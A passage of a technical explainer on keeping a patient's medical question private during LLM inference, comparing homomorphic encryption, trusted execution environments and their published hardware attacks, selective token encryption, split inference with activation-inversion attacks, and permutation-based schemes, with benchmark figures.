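For instance, if the halved scores give weights of 0.6 and 0.4, squaring those weights gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing both squares by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31, the weights for the full scores. Themis uses two such rounds in most layers and five in the last.

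Division is also unavailable, so each round needs a polynomial for an inverse square root. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), the encrypted Llama-2-7B uses a polynomial of degree 128 for this and one of degree 15 for the exponential. But each row of scores shares one normalization factor, so the server can collect these few factors in a small ciphertext and do the difficult calculation and the bootstrapping there. The many scores go through only eight levels and need no bootstrapping.

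The feed-forward network multiplies by unencrypted weights again, widening each token to 14,336 numbers, and applies a polynomial in place of SiLU. Llama's normalization divides each row by its root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it too needs an inverse square root. The server evaluates these polynomials on all slots at once. A polynomial of degree *d* takes about log₂ *d* levels and about √*d* multiplications of ciphertexts, so a higher degree means more bootstrapping and more arithmetic.

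### Why a few large values slow everything down

A polynomial can follow a curve like SiLU only within a chosen range, and outside it the polynomial soon shoots off towards infinity. The range must therefore include the largest value that may occur. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound for the degree that suffices:

*d* ≥ *h* (*C*/τ)^(1/*r*).

Here *h* is half the width of the range, τ is the largest permitted error, and *C* and *r* depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the range doubles the degree given by the bound. Very smooth functions need a lower degree, but it still rises with the range. Since the server can't see which slots contain large values, it has to use the high-degree polynomial for all of them.

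Llama models produce a small number of extreme values. Park and colleagues measured values as high as 2,244 at the input to the normalization step. Such large values are a problem for bootstrapping, which requires numbers between −1 and 1. The server can divide by the largest possible value before bootstrapping and multiply by it afterwards, but the multiplication also magnifies the error. With a maximum of 2,400, the result loses about 11 bits of precision, nearly all of the 12 that Park and colleagues aim for.

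Park and colleagues combine two remedies from ordinary model compression. Many of the extreme values appear when the model first processes certain special tokens, which later tokens then attend to heavily. One remedy is to put such tokens in a fixed prefix before every question and compute their keys and values in advance. The prefix is the same for everyone and reveals nothing, so the server can handle it unencrypted. With the prefix in place, the largest input to normalization fell from 2,244 to under 8.

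Other outliers always occur at the same positions among a token's 4,096 numbers. Rotating the token's vector geometrically, rather than moving numbers between slots, can reduce these outliers. For example, a rotation can turn (0, 0, 0, 8) into (4, −4, −4, 4), which has the same length but a largest value half as big. The provider multiplies the neighboring weight matrices by matching rotations in advance, so the model's output stays the same and the server does no extra work. Together, the prefix and the rotation shrank the relevant range from about 2,400 to 6.

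Accepting a larger error also lowers the degree. Fan and colleagues added random errors to an unencrypted model to find out how much error each function could tolerate. SiLU tolerated about 80 times the error they had first allowed, which reduced its average degree from 64 to 23. Benchmarks on medical tasks give a first idea of how such approximations affect medical answers.

Both groups derive their ranges from sample texts. Fan and colleagues found that encyclopedia articles and general web text gave similar ranges. They add a 20% margin but note that this doesn't guarantee that every input stays within the limits. A question that combines porphyria, givosiran and a husband who has moved out may well stay within them, but neither group tested clinical text. If a value did leave its range, the server couldn't detect this, because it handles only ciphertexts. The teacher would probably get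 nonsense, which is easier to spot than a plausible wrong dose.

### Processing the question

NEXUS (2024) was the first system to run a transformer entirely under homomorphic encryption, without the client's help during the computation. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, its designers timed the operations individually and added up the results, leaving out the time needed to convert between the different packing layouts the operations used. THOR (2025) ran BERT-base from start to finish, taking ten minutes for 128 tokens on one A100 GPU.

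*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same THOR algorithm in 24.6 seconds on one A100. The two runs used the same model and the same type of chip, so the 24-fold speedup comes from better programming. TurboFHE measures how long each operation and data transfer takes on a given machine, then plans how to divide the work among that machine's GPUs.

Text-generating models are much larger than BERT-base, and several of the published times cover only prefill. In the table, a dash means no time is available for that phase.

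| System | Model | Hardware | Encrypted input | Prefill | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium, December 2025 | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 128 tokens | 295 s | – |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 85 s | 33 s |
| Cachemir, February 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 64 tokens | – | 97 s |
| Themis, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 366 s | – |
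| TurboFHE, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 tokens | 94.5 s | – |
| TurboFHE, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 128 tokens | 25.3 s | – |

The times in the table were measured in different ways. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Themis in sequence, leaving out only the client's part. Park and colleagues timed one layer and multiplied by 32. Their January system also ran on gaming cards, which cost far less than the H100s that *Cerium* used.

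In slides from March 2026, Park and colleagues report that prefill with 128 encrypted tokens takes 15 seconds on eight RTX 5090s, a newer gaming card. They also report one second between tokens but don't explain how they got that figure. A single layer took one second in January, so the figure may leave out the other 31 layers.

TurboFHE and Themis can be compared fairly directly because both ran Llama-3-8B with 128 private tokens on one H100. TurboFHE took about a quarter as long as Themis. For this test, You and colleagues rebuilt the Park group's algorithm, which packs the numbers differently for the large matrix products. Fan and colleagues also considered this packing, but their software library could not yet convert between the two formats.

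TurboFHE's prefill is only 3.7 times as fast on eight H100s as on one. Softmax and normalization contain chains of bootstrappings, and each bootstrapping can start only after the previous one finishes. Splitting a single bootstrapping among eight H100s makes it only 1.6 times as fast, because the chips must repeatedly exchange intermediate results.

### Writing the answer with an encrypted cache

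The teacher wants a 200-token answer, and prefill produces only the first token. At the rates Park and colleagues report, generating the other 199 would take another hour and fifty minutes.

As with secret sharing, either the phone or the server can choose each token. If the phone chooses, it decrypts the scores and sends back the token's encrypted embedding, which takes one exchange of messages per token. The phone must not share the decrypted scores, because the small errors in them can help an attacker recover the secret key. If the server chooses, it must do so under encryption. Park and colleagues mention published methods for this but did not include one, so their 33-second figure excludes that step.

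Decoding also leaves most of the ciphertext slots unused, because it processes one token at a time and each token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of the slots. Earlier systems such as NEXUS, THOR and MOAI don't keep an encrypted KV cache that can grow, so they would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

Cachemir solves both problems with one layout. For a product with the weights, the server fills the empty slots with copies of the token's numbers, so that it can multiply them by eight diagonals of the weight matrix at once. For the largest vectors tested, this took 52 rotations, where padding an older method with zeros took 375. The keys of eight successive tokens then share a ciphertext. With two tokens of four numbers each, the order would be

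*k*₀₀, *k*₁₀, *k*₀₁, *k*₁₁, *k*₀₂, *k*₁₂, *k*₀₃, *k*₁₃,

where the first digit is the token and the second is the position within it. When the model writes another token, the server shifts the new key into the free slots and adds it to the ciphertext. It can often combine the necessary masking with a multiplication that it has to do anyway, so extending the cache costs almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues estimate that, on an ordinary processor, a layer would take 67 times as long with THOR as with their method, Cachemir, partly because THOR has no cache. They calculated THOR's time from its number of operations. On the A100, Cachemir takes 3.02 seconds per layer, or 97 seconds per token. This is the sum of separately timed parts, including a share of the prefill, for a text that grows from 64 tokens to 512. The teacher's answer would take more than five hours on that single GPU.

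The encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens takes up about 17 gigabytes, and the encoded weights take up hundreds more. Many patients can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache encrypted under her own key.

### Public guidelines and an encrypted patient

A hospital may want to give the model several pages of instructions before the patient's question. These instructions aren't secret, so encrypting them would waste computation. Park and colleagues therefore split the prompt. In their test, the server processed the first 3,968 tokens without encryption, at ordinary speed, and stored the attention keys and values. The remaining 128 tokens, the length of the teacher's question, were encrypted.

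The public part of the prompt has to come before the question. Each token draws only on earlier ones, so the keys and values of the guidelines don't depend on the question that follows. If the assistant looked up another guideline after the question, its keys and values would depend on the question, so the server would have to process that guideline under encryption even if it were on the hospital's website.

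Leaving the public context unencrypted reduces the computation but doesn't eliminate it. Each of the 128 private tokens gets a score for each of the 3,968 public ones, which makes 507,904 encrypted scores per head, 31 times as many as the private tokens have among themselves. The public tokens' keys and values are unencrypted, so multiplying by them avoids the slow multiplication of two ciphertexts. But bootstrapping half a million scores for every head would take far too long, so Park and colleagues designed a softmax that doesn't require bootstrapping the scores.

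The choice of guidelines can reveal a patient's diagnosis. If the hospital puts its porphyria guideline before the teacher's question, the provider can infer her diagnosis from the public part without decrypting anything. To prevent this, the hospital would have to use the same text for everyone, such as rules on when to send a patient to an emergency department, or cover so many diseases that the selection reveals little. Roughly 3,000 words fit into 3,968 tokens, which leaves little room for rare diseases. The server can also process a fixed text once and reuse the keys and values for every patient.

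Conversations pose the same problem. In an example from the slides, Park and colleagues have a user discuss tea houses in Taipei without encryption and turn it on only before naming a street and a time. That works when the sensitive detail comes last, but a patient who first mentions stomach pain and missed meals without encryption has already told the provider much of what the encryption is supposed to hide.

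### Lookup tables instead of polynomials

TFHE, another homomorphic scheme, avoids polynomial approximations. Its bootstrapping applies a lookup table to the encrypted value while refreshing it, so the server can compute any function whose inputs fit in the table. The standard version handles only a few binary digits at a time, which is too coarse for a language model. When Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference*, rounded the nonlinear layers of GPT-2 to four binary digits, its perplexity rose from 24 to more than 6,000. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

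Their system, TIGER, looks up 20 binary digits and uses the function's slope at that point to correct for the rest. It computes the matrix products in CKKS and converts the ciphertexts back and forth. Chen and colleagues estimate 986 seconds for one layer of GPT-2, of which the nonlinear functions take 971 and the matrix products 0.3. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so one pass would take more than three hours. Themis evaluates the polynomials in about 0.3 seconds per layer of a far larger model, although on a faster chip. Lookup tables are more precise, but for now they are too slow for a language model's users.

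### Dedicated chips

For years, engineers have proposed special chips for homomorphic encryption, and You and colleagues cite designs from 2022 onwards. GPUs have the advantage that anyone can already rent them. The software in *Cerium* (2025) aims to narrow the gap between GPUs and such chips, and also handles encrypted models with terabytes of data.

The hardware company Cornami (2025) announced an encrypted language model with the startup DESILO and promised "real-world speed and accuracy". This vendor's claim can't be compared with the GPU results without measured times for a named model.

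A better chip would have to move data faster as well as calculate faster. The RTX 5090 can do about three times as many integer operations per second as the H100, yet You and colleagues found the H100 faster on encrypted BERT-base. They attribute most of its lead to its faster memory, which speeds up calculations that read large helper keys and encoded weights. This suggests that a dedicated chip would gain most by keeping the helper keys close to the arithmetic units.

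In *Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 systems based on CKKS and put encrypted inference at roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Even a chip a hundred times faster than today's GPUs would leave a hundredfold slowdown. Only a fifth of the systems kept the entire prompt encrypted while running a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts of it. The researchers consider the method workable in principle but still impractical for many uses where a person waits for the answer.

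## Running the model inside protected hardware

A server could answer the teacher's question at almost normal speed if it were allowed to decrypt the question. A trusted execution environment (TEE) allows this, but only inside an area meant to be closed even to the machine's owner. The phone sends the encrypted question to the chip, which decrypts it, runs the ordinary model on unencrypted data, and encrypts the answer before it leaves. The server doesn't have to replace softmax with a polynomial or share the work with a partner, and the protection doesn't change the model's answers.

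Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read everything in their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's confidential mode, available since the H100, extends this protection to the GPU.

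### Checking the server before sending the question

Any operator could claim that a server is protected, so the phone has to verify this before it sends anything. This check is called attestation, and its details differ between systems.

When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a long number, called a measurement, that works like a fingerprint of the software it loads. If the provider adds one line of code that saves every question, the measurement changes completely. The software also generates a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one that stays in protected memory.

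The phone then sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing the measurement, the public key and the random number, which is included so that the provider can't replay an old report. The signing key comes with a certificate that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of those it accepts. If everything matches, it encrypts the question so that only the private key inside the machine can decrypt it. Otherwise, it doesn't send the question.

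The GPU produces its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of reports has passed.

A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that logs every question would still produce a valid report. Someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the measurement on the phone's list. If the provider supplies both the server software and the app, it also controls that list and could add a new measurement in the next update without the teacher noticing.

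### What happens to the question inside

The hypervisor passes on the encrypted question but cannot read it. Software inside the virtual machine decrypts the question and splits it into tokens. The processor encrypts all data it writes to the server's memory modules and decrypts that data when reading it back.

The tokens are also encrypted on their way to the GPU, because the link runs outside both chips. The GPU decrypts them and runs prefill and decoding as usual, with the KV cache in its own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, point out that the H100 doesn't encrypt this memory, unlike the newer Blackwell generation. After each pass, the next token goes back over the encrypted link, and the software encrypts the finished text for the phone.

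At four bytes per token, the teacher's question takes up 512 bytes, so encrypting it takes almost no time. Encryption slows model loading much more. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted link carried between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 52 without protection. At those rates, a 140-gigabyte model takes 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of three. A provider that keeps one model on the GPU loads it only once. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped several models in and out of one H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without the protection.

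### What the patient has to trust

Unlike homomorphic encryption, this approach puts the question in readable form on someone else's machine, so the teacher has to trust more people. The chip maker designed the isolation and vouches for every signature. The developers of the attested software must not leak the question, whether through a bug or on purpose. The data center operator has to keep attackers away from the hardware, even though the design is meant to protect the question from the operator too.

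In return she gets a protection that homomorphic encryption lacks. An attested server can't secretly switch to a cheaper model, as long as the measured software also checks the model's weights. The same isolation hides the weights from the cloud company, which matters to a provider that runs its model on rented machines.

A court order to the provider would yield only the data that the attested software keeps. If the software keeps nothing, the court could still order a change to it, but phones would reject the new version unless someone added it to their list of accepted versions.

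Andreoletti and colleagues regard protected hardware as the option for large-scale use today and fully homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal. The speeds seem to support this view, but they give little indication of how well the hardware resists attacks.

### How much slower the model runs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report that the loss ranges from nothing to about 40%. In the table, throughput is the number of tokens or requests the server completes per second.

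| Study | Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Tokens in / out | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama-2-7B | varied | varied | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 100 | – | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | – | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 64 | – | 39% |
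| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | 1,024 / 256 | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 16 | 32,768 / 2,048 | none measurable |

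The arithmetic runs at full speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, traced the slowdown to communication between the processor and the GPU, where each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. vLLM, a widely used serving program, sends about 185 commands per pass, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. With eight users at once, a pass of a nine-billion-weight model took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, so a 200-token answer would take 1.4 seconds instead of 0.9. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single batch removes most of the added time.

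The 39% loss instead occurs because, in confidential mode, standard software makes the GPU wait for each token to be copied back to the processor before starting on the next. Normally the GPU starts the next token during the copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread brought the loss on one GPU below 1%, so a hospital comparing offers should ask about the software version as well as the chip.

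Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over encrypted links. Most of the traffic that slows the model comes during prefill, so a long answer spreads the delay over more tokens. The teacher's 200-token answer is closest to the row with a 14% loss. In that test, each of the 32 users received about 46 tokens per second instead of 53, so 200 tokens would take 4.4 seconds instead of 3.8. With a single user, the same machine showed no loss. Combining H100s is harder because the direct links between them are unprotected, so the data has to go through the processor instead.

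Wang and colleagues at Mozilla also report that the first token took 22% longer to arrive with Mistral-7B and 28% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B. These increases probably reflect queueing more than encryption, because the tests sent ten requests per second to Mistral and five to Qwen, while the server completed at most about 1.5 and 1 per second in their other experiment. That experiment kept a fixed number of requests in progress, and the median response took 12% to 16% longer for Mistral and about 9% longer for Qwen at most load levels.

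*EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a system for confidential AI, also reports that overhead on an H200 is high for small inputs and batches, then falls as they grow and arithmetic takes up more of the time.

A model can also run in a protected processor without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B under Intel TDX with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens, at a loss of 6% to 11%. Each token took well under a fifth of a second, faster than most people read. With 70 billion weights, the model no longer fitted in one processor's memory and fell behind reading speed. (Some designs therefore keep only part of the work in the protected processor and hand the rest to an ordinary GPU.)

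### Attacks with a device on the memory bus

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken these protections in the laboratory. Several of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

The TEE.fail attack, made public in October 2025, reads the encrypted traffic on that connection. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built the device for the attack from second-hand parts for under $1,000, but they also needed control of the server's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

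Server processors encrypt memory so that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows what some ciphertexts stand for can therefore recognize them when they recur. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract a key that Intel's processors use for attestation, which let them sign a report for any software on any computer. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own and ran an unprotected language model interface that passed every check.

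A break-in at one machine can therefore undermine the check on others. The teacher's phone would accept a forged report from an unprotected computer and encrypt her question to it. The attacker would still have to route her connection to that computer, which is easy for a dishonest cloud operator and much harder for anyone else.

The DDRop attack, from September 2026, uses an interposer board built from $159 of parts. When the processor writes a new value, the board can make the memory module discard it. The old value stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't tell that it is out of date. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used this to switch another customer's virtual machine on Intel TDX into debug mode and copy its memory in readable form. That worked only in TDX's default mode. They could also forge the measurement of their own virtual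 machine, even in the stricter mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier interposers that tampered with memory worked only on the older DDR4 type.

The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine once and can do the rest in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that this access could come through rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, or legal compulsion by the authorities.

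Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view. Intel told them that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. In response, some operators check a server's location or accept only specific processors known to be in a guarded building. These checks limit the damage from stolen keys, but they again require some of the trust in the operator that the hardware was supposed to replace.

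### Attacks by software alone

Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, published in November 2026, need no interposer. One of them, Mior, interferes while SEV-SNP is starting up. *Mior* (2026) explains that a security processor on the chip fills in a table recording who may use each page of memory. The attacker diverts these writes to a device such as a graphics card, so part of the real table stays empty. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers could then read and change a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They could also make a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one. The attacker has to control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the server's start-up software), as a cloud operator does.

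The Skyfall attack requires only control of the hypervisor. It recovers data that the processor leaves in its cache, and the researchers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key. *SKYFALL* also describes leaks from other protected areas of AMD processors.

AMD treated these attacks differently from the interposer attacks, because SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a hostile hypervisor and BIOS. AMD issued fixes dated August 12, before publication, and planned to give server makers further firmware in November and December. Customers still depend on the cloud operator to install them. Attestation can help if the report includes the firmware version and the phone rejects old versions.

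Another weakness is that attestation proves which software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's Private Processing is among the affected systems.

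Researchers know less about what a language model's behavior reveals. The host can observe when the machine is busy and how much data it sends, and can work out at least the rough length of the answer. NVIDIA switches off fine-grained timers and profiling in confidential mode to limit such leaks. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) finds that nobody has systematically studied whether patterns in attention or KV cache access reveal the text. Yaluhin (2026) surveyed methods for confidential inference and found that none of the schemes based on trusted hardware accounted for side channels of this kind, even though these are the leaks to which such schemes are most exposed.

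Despite these attacks, the teacher is well protected against a curious employee who can read logs but can't control the server or physically access it. She is much less protected against a determined operator.

### Apple, Google and WhatsApp

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. At first, it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud.

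Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists five requirements, which are the same in Apple's own data centers and in third-party ones. The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards (stateless computation). The system must enforce its promises technically ("enforceable guarantees"). Staff get no special access to a running server, even to fix a fault. An attacker shouldn't be able to single out one user's requests. Finally, outsiders must be able to verify all this. Apple publishes the server software and records its measurements in a public log. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose measurements appear there, so a secret version for one user would have to appear in the log too.

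Private Cloud Compute runs on different hardware on Google Cloud than on Apple's own servers. Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud* quotes Apple as naming NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks both broke TDX, so the physical security of Google's buildings now matters to Apple's users as well. According to InfoQ (2026), the service was in preview during the summer, Apple's own servers stay in use, and the companies haven't disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses. Apple planned to release an updated security guide later in the year.

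In November 2025, Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for features on Pixel phones.

WhatsApp's Private Processing brings AI functions to encrypted chats, and Meta is extending it to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*). Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) object in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Encrypted messaging rests on the assumption that a conversation is private to the people in it, and sending its content to a server strains that assumption even if the server is protected. If the teacher tells a friend about her porphyria and the friend asks for a summary of the chat, her diagnosis goes to the server without her having any say.

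Outsiders can check published software and compare measurements, but they can't look inside a chip, find out whether someone has stolen a signing key, or watch the server racks. An independent company can take over part of the checking. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, provides attestation for Google Cloud's confidential machines that doesn't rely on Google's own verification.

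### A hospital's own protected server

A hospital can rent protected machines directly. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that Microsoft and Google offered H100s with confidential mode. The hospital would pick a model with public weights, install it in a confidential virtual machine and write the list of accepted measurements itself. Its clinicians' questions would then never reach a model provider, and the cloud company would handle only encrypted data.

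If the assistant looks up patient records, the database and the search also have to run inside the protected machine, or the host could see which records the assistant retrieves for each question. Chrapek and colleagues tested this setup with a complete search database under Intel TDX and found that it ran 6% to 7% slower than without the protection.

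## Protecting only part of the question or the model

Full cryptographic protection is slow with a large model, and protected hardware requires trusting the chip maker and others. Several designs avoid both problems by protecting only some of the words or some of the computation. Most run at close to normal speed on ordinary GPUs. How well they protect the teacher depends on what someone can work out from the unprotected part.

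### Encrypting only the sensitive words

A hospital could encrypt the words that identify a patient and leave the rest readable. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (Sheth, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes HERALD, a system that does this on the user's side. One program marks medical terms and personal details, and a second marks important nouns and numbers that the first may have missed. HERALD reduces each marked word to its dictionary form, so that "fractures" and "fracture" count as the same word. It then encrypts the word with a secret key and puts markers around the result. The same word always gives the same ciphertext, so a model can learn to use the ciphertext like a foreign word.

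If capital letters stand for the ciphertexts, the provider might receive the teacher's question as "I have A and take B, a monthly C. I have hardly eaten since my D moved out. Could this bring on an E?" Any reader can still tell that the writer has hardly eaten since someone moved out and fears that this will trigger something. Most readers might guess diabetes or epilepsy, but a doctor could well think of porphyria. Sheth and colleagues give a similar example, in which encrypting "HIV" in a sentence about a patient's test leaves the words "came back positive" readable.

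Repeated words give an attacker further clues. If all patients of a hospital share a key, "porphyria" becomes the same string in every note, so an attacker who infers the word from the context of one note can recognize it in all the others. An attacker can also compare how often each string occurs with how common diseases are. Sheth and colleagues concede both points. They claim only that nobody can efficiently decrypt a word without the key, and they suggest encrypting more words where guessing from context is a concern. The claim about decryption does not hold for fuzzy hashing, one of the two best-performing variants, because it uses no key. Anyone can hash a medical dictionary and look for matches.

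Like software that removes names, HERALD can miss sensitive words. Its rule for nouns and numbers reduces this risk but leaves verbs such as "eaten" readable.

Encryption also prevents the model from using much of what it learned in training. A chatbot that learned about porphyria from texts containing the word can't connect that information to an unfamiliar encrypted string. Sheth and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models of up to eight billion weights on encrypted exam questions. The table shows the share of correct answers with format-preserving encryption, the other leading variant, where guessing would give 25%.

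| Encrypted part | Llama-3-Med42-8B on MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B on MedQA-USMLE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 56.3% |
| Sensitive words in the question | 68.3% | 49.7% |
| Sensitive words in the question and the answer choices | 57.7% | 39.3% |
| The whole question | 53.1% | 34.6% |
| The whole question and the answer choices | 38.6% | 25.8% |

The loss is as small as seven or eight points only when the answer choices stay readable. On MedMCQA, the model got 53% right with every word of the question encrypted, so the choices evidently help a great deal. The teacher has no list of answers to choose from, so the third row is probably a better guide for her. If "porphyria" and "givosiran" never came up in the fine-tuning questions, the model would also have to answer without knowing what either of them is.

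HERALD adds little delay. The median response took 194 milliseconds instead of 169, mainly because ciphertexts break up into more tokens than ordinary words.

### Keeping the first layers on the patient's device

In split inference, the phone runs the first few layers of the model and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the server, which runs the rest. Splitting doesn't change the answer, because the arithmetic is the same. Five of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B take up roughly two gigabytes, which a recent phone can hold. For the teacher's 128 tokens, the phone would send about one megabyte.

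The server can turn the activations back into text. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, assume that the server follows the protocol and knows the weights of the layers on the phone, which is realistic if the provider supplied them. Their attack starts with random embeddings, runs them through those layers and compares the result with the activations the phone sent. It adjusts the embeddings up to 2,000 times to reduce the difference, then picks the nearest word in the embedding table for each position.

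They tested this on questions that patients had sent to doctors through the website iCliniq, which average 112 tokens, about as long as the teacher's. With the first five layers on the device, the attack recovered 99.5% of the tokens from Qwen3-30B, the largest model tested. On general questions and a model with eight billion weights, the attack took about seven minutes per question on one gaming graphics card. Fan, Wang and colleagues cite a mathematical result that different inputs produce different activations in almost all language models. This helps to explain the attack's success, because the activations then determine the text and the attacker only has to search for it.

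Adding random noise to the activations protects the question only when the noise is strong enough to ruin the answers. At a variance of 0.1, the attack still recovered 96% of the tokens from Qwen3-30B. At a variance of 1, it recovered 16%. But when Fan, Wang and colleagues added that much noise to a smaller model, its answers to patients scored 0.9 out of 4.

Their own defense, PriPert, sets some activations to zero, chosen so that a small change in the activations causes a large error in the reconstructed text. The table compares PriPert with zeroing the smallest values, using patients' questions to Qwen3-30B. GPT-4o graded the answers for accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 4.

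| Activations set to zero | Tokens recovered, smallest values zeroed | Answer score | Tokens recovered, PriPert | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% | 2.6 | 90.4% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 96.7% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 45.2% | 1.3 | 15.6% | 2.0 |

PriPert is clearly better, but the 44% of the teacher's tokens that an attacker recovers may include all the important ones. Medical terms are also easier to recover than everyday words because their embeddings lie far from those of other words, so it takes a larger error to make the attacker pick the wrong one. Fan, Wang and colleagues prove a minimum reconstruction error for a given amount of disturbance, which limits the search for the nearest word. The proof doesn't cover what a reader can guess from the words that are recovered.

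The basic split also leaves the answer unprotected, because the server chooses each token. Keeping the last layers on the phone as well would prevent this. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that partly does so. The device computes the embeddings and part of the output layer, and chooses the tokens. It also runs a small draft model that proposes several tokens ahead. The full system takes up to 46% less time per token than a simple split. But the device sends the chosen tokens to the cloud, which needs them to check the drafts and extend its cache. The cloud company could therefore read the advice to the teacher even if it couldn't reconstruct her question. The paper states that the system offers no formal guarantee and that the cloud works on decrypted activations.

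### Shuffling the numbers by a secret permutation

The result of a matrix multiplication stays the same if the numbers and the weights change places together. Take the numbers (2, 5, 1) and the weights (3, 1, 4), which give 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. Shuffled to (5, 1, 2) and (1, 4, 3), they give 5 + 4 + 6, which is also 15. In matrix form, with *P* as the permutation,

(*xP*)(*P*ᵀ*W*) = *xW*.

*STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete three-party system on this, with some additional scaling. The model's developer shuffles the rows and columns of every weight matrix and gives the shuffled model to a cloud company. The user's device receives only the permutations for the input and the output. It shuffles the numbers within each token's embedding, sends them to the cloud, and unshuffles the result. GELU treats each number separately, and normalization doesn't depend on the order within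 a row, so the cloud can compute both as usual. STIP can't shuffle the order of the tokens, because a text-generating model's computation depends on which ones come later. The cloud company therefore still sees the number of tokens and their order.

STIP slows the model only slightly and leaves its output unchanged. Yuan and colleagues report a latency of 31.7 milliseconds for LLaMA2-7B. They also ran STIP for three months in a live service with a model of 70 billion weights, where it added 12% to the response time.

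To argue that it is secure, they derive an upper limit on the distance correlation between the original and the shuffled data, which measures how strongly the two depend on each other. They also argue that known attacks fail, including trying every permutation. The number of possible orders for the 4,096 numbers that represent a token in LLaMA2-7B has about 13,000 digits.

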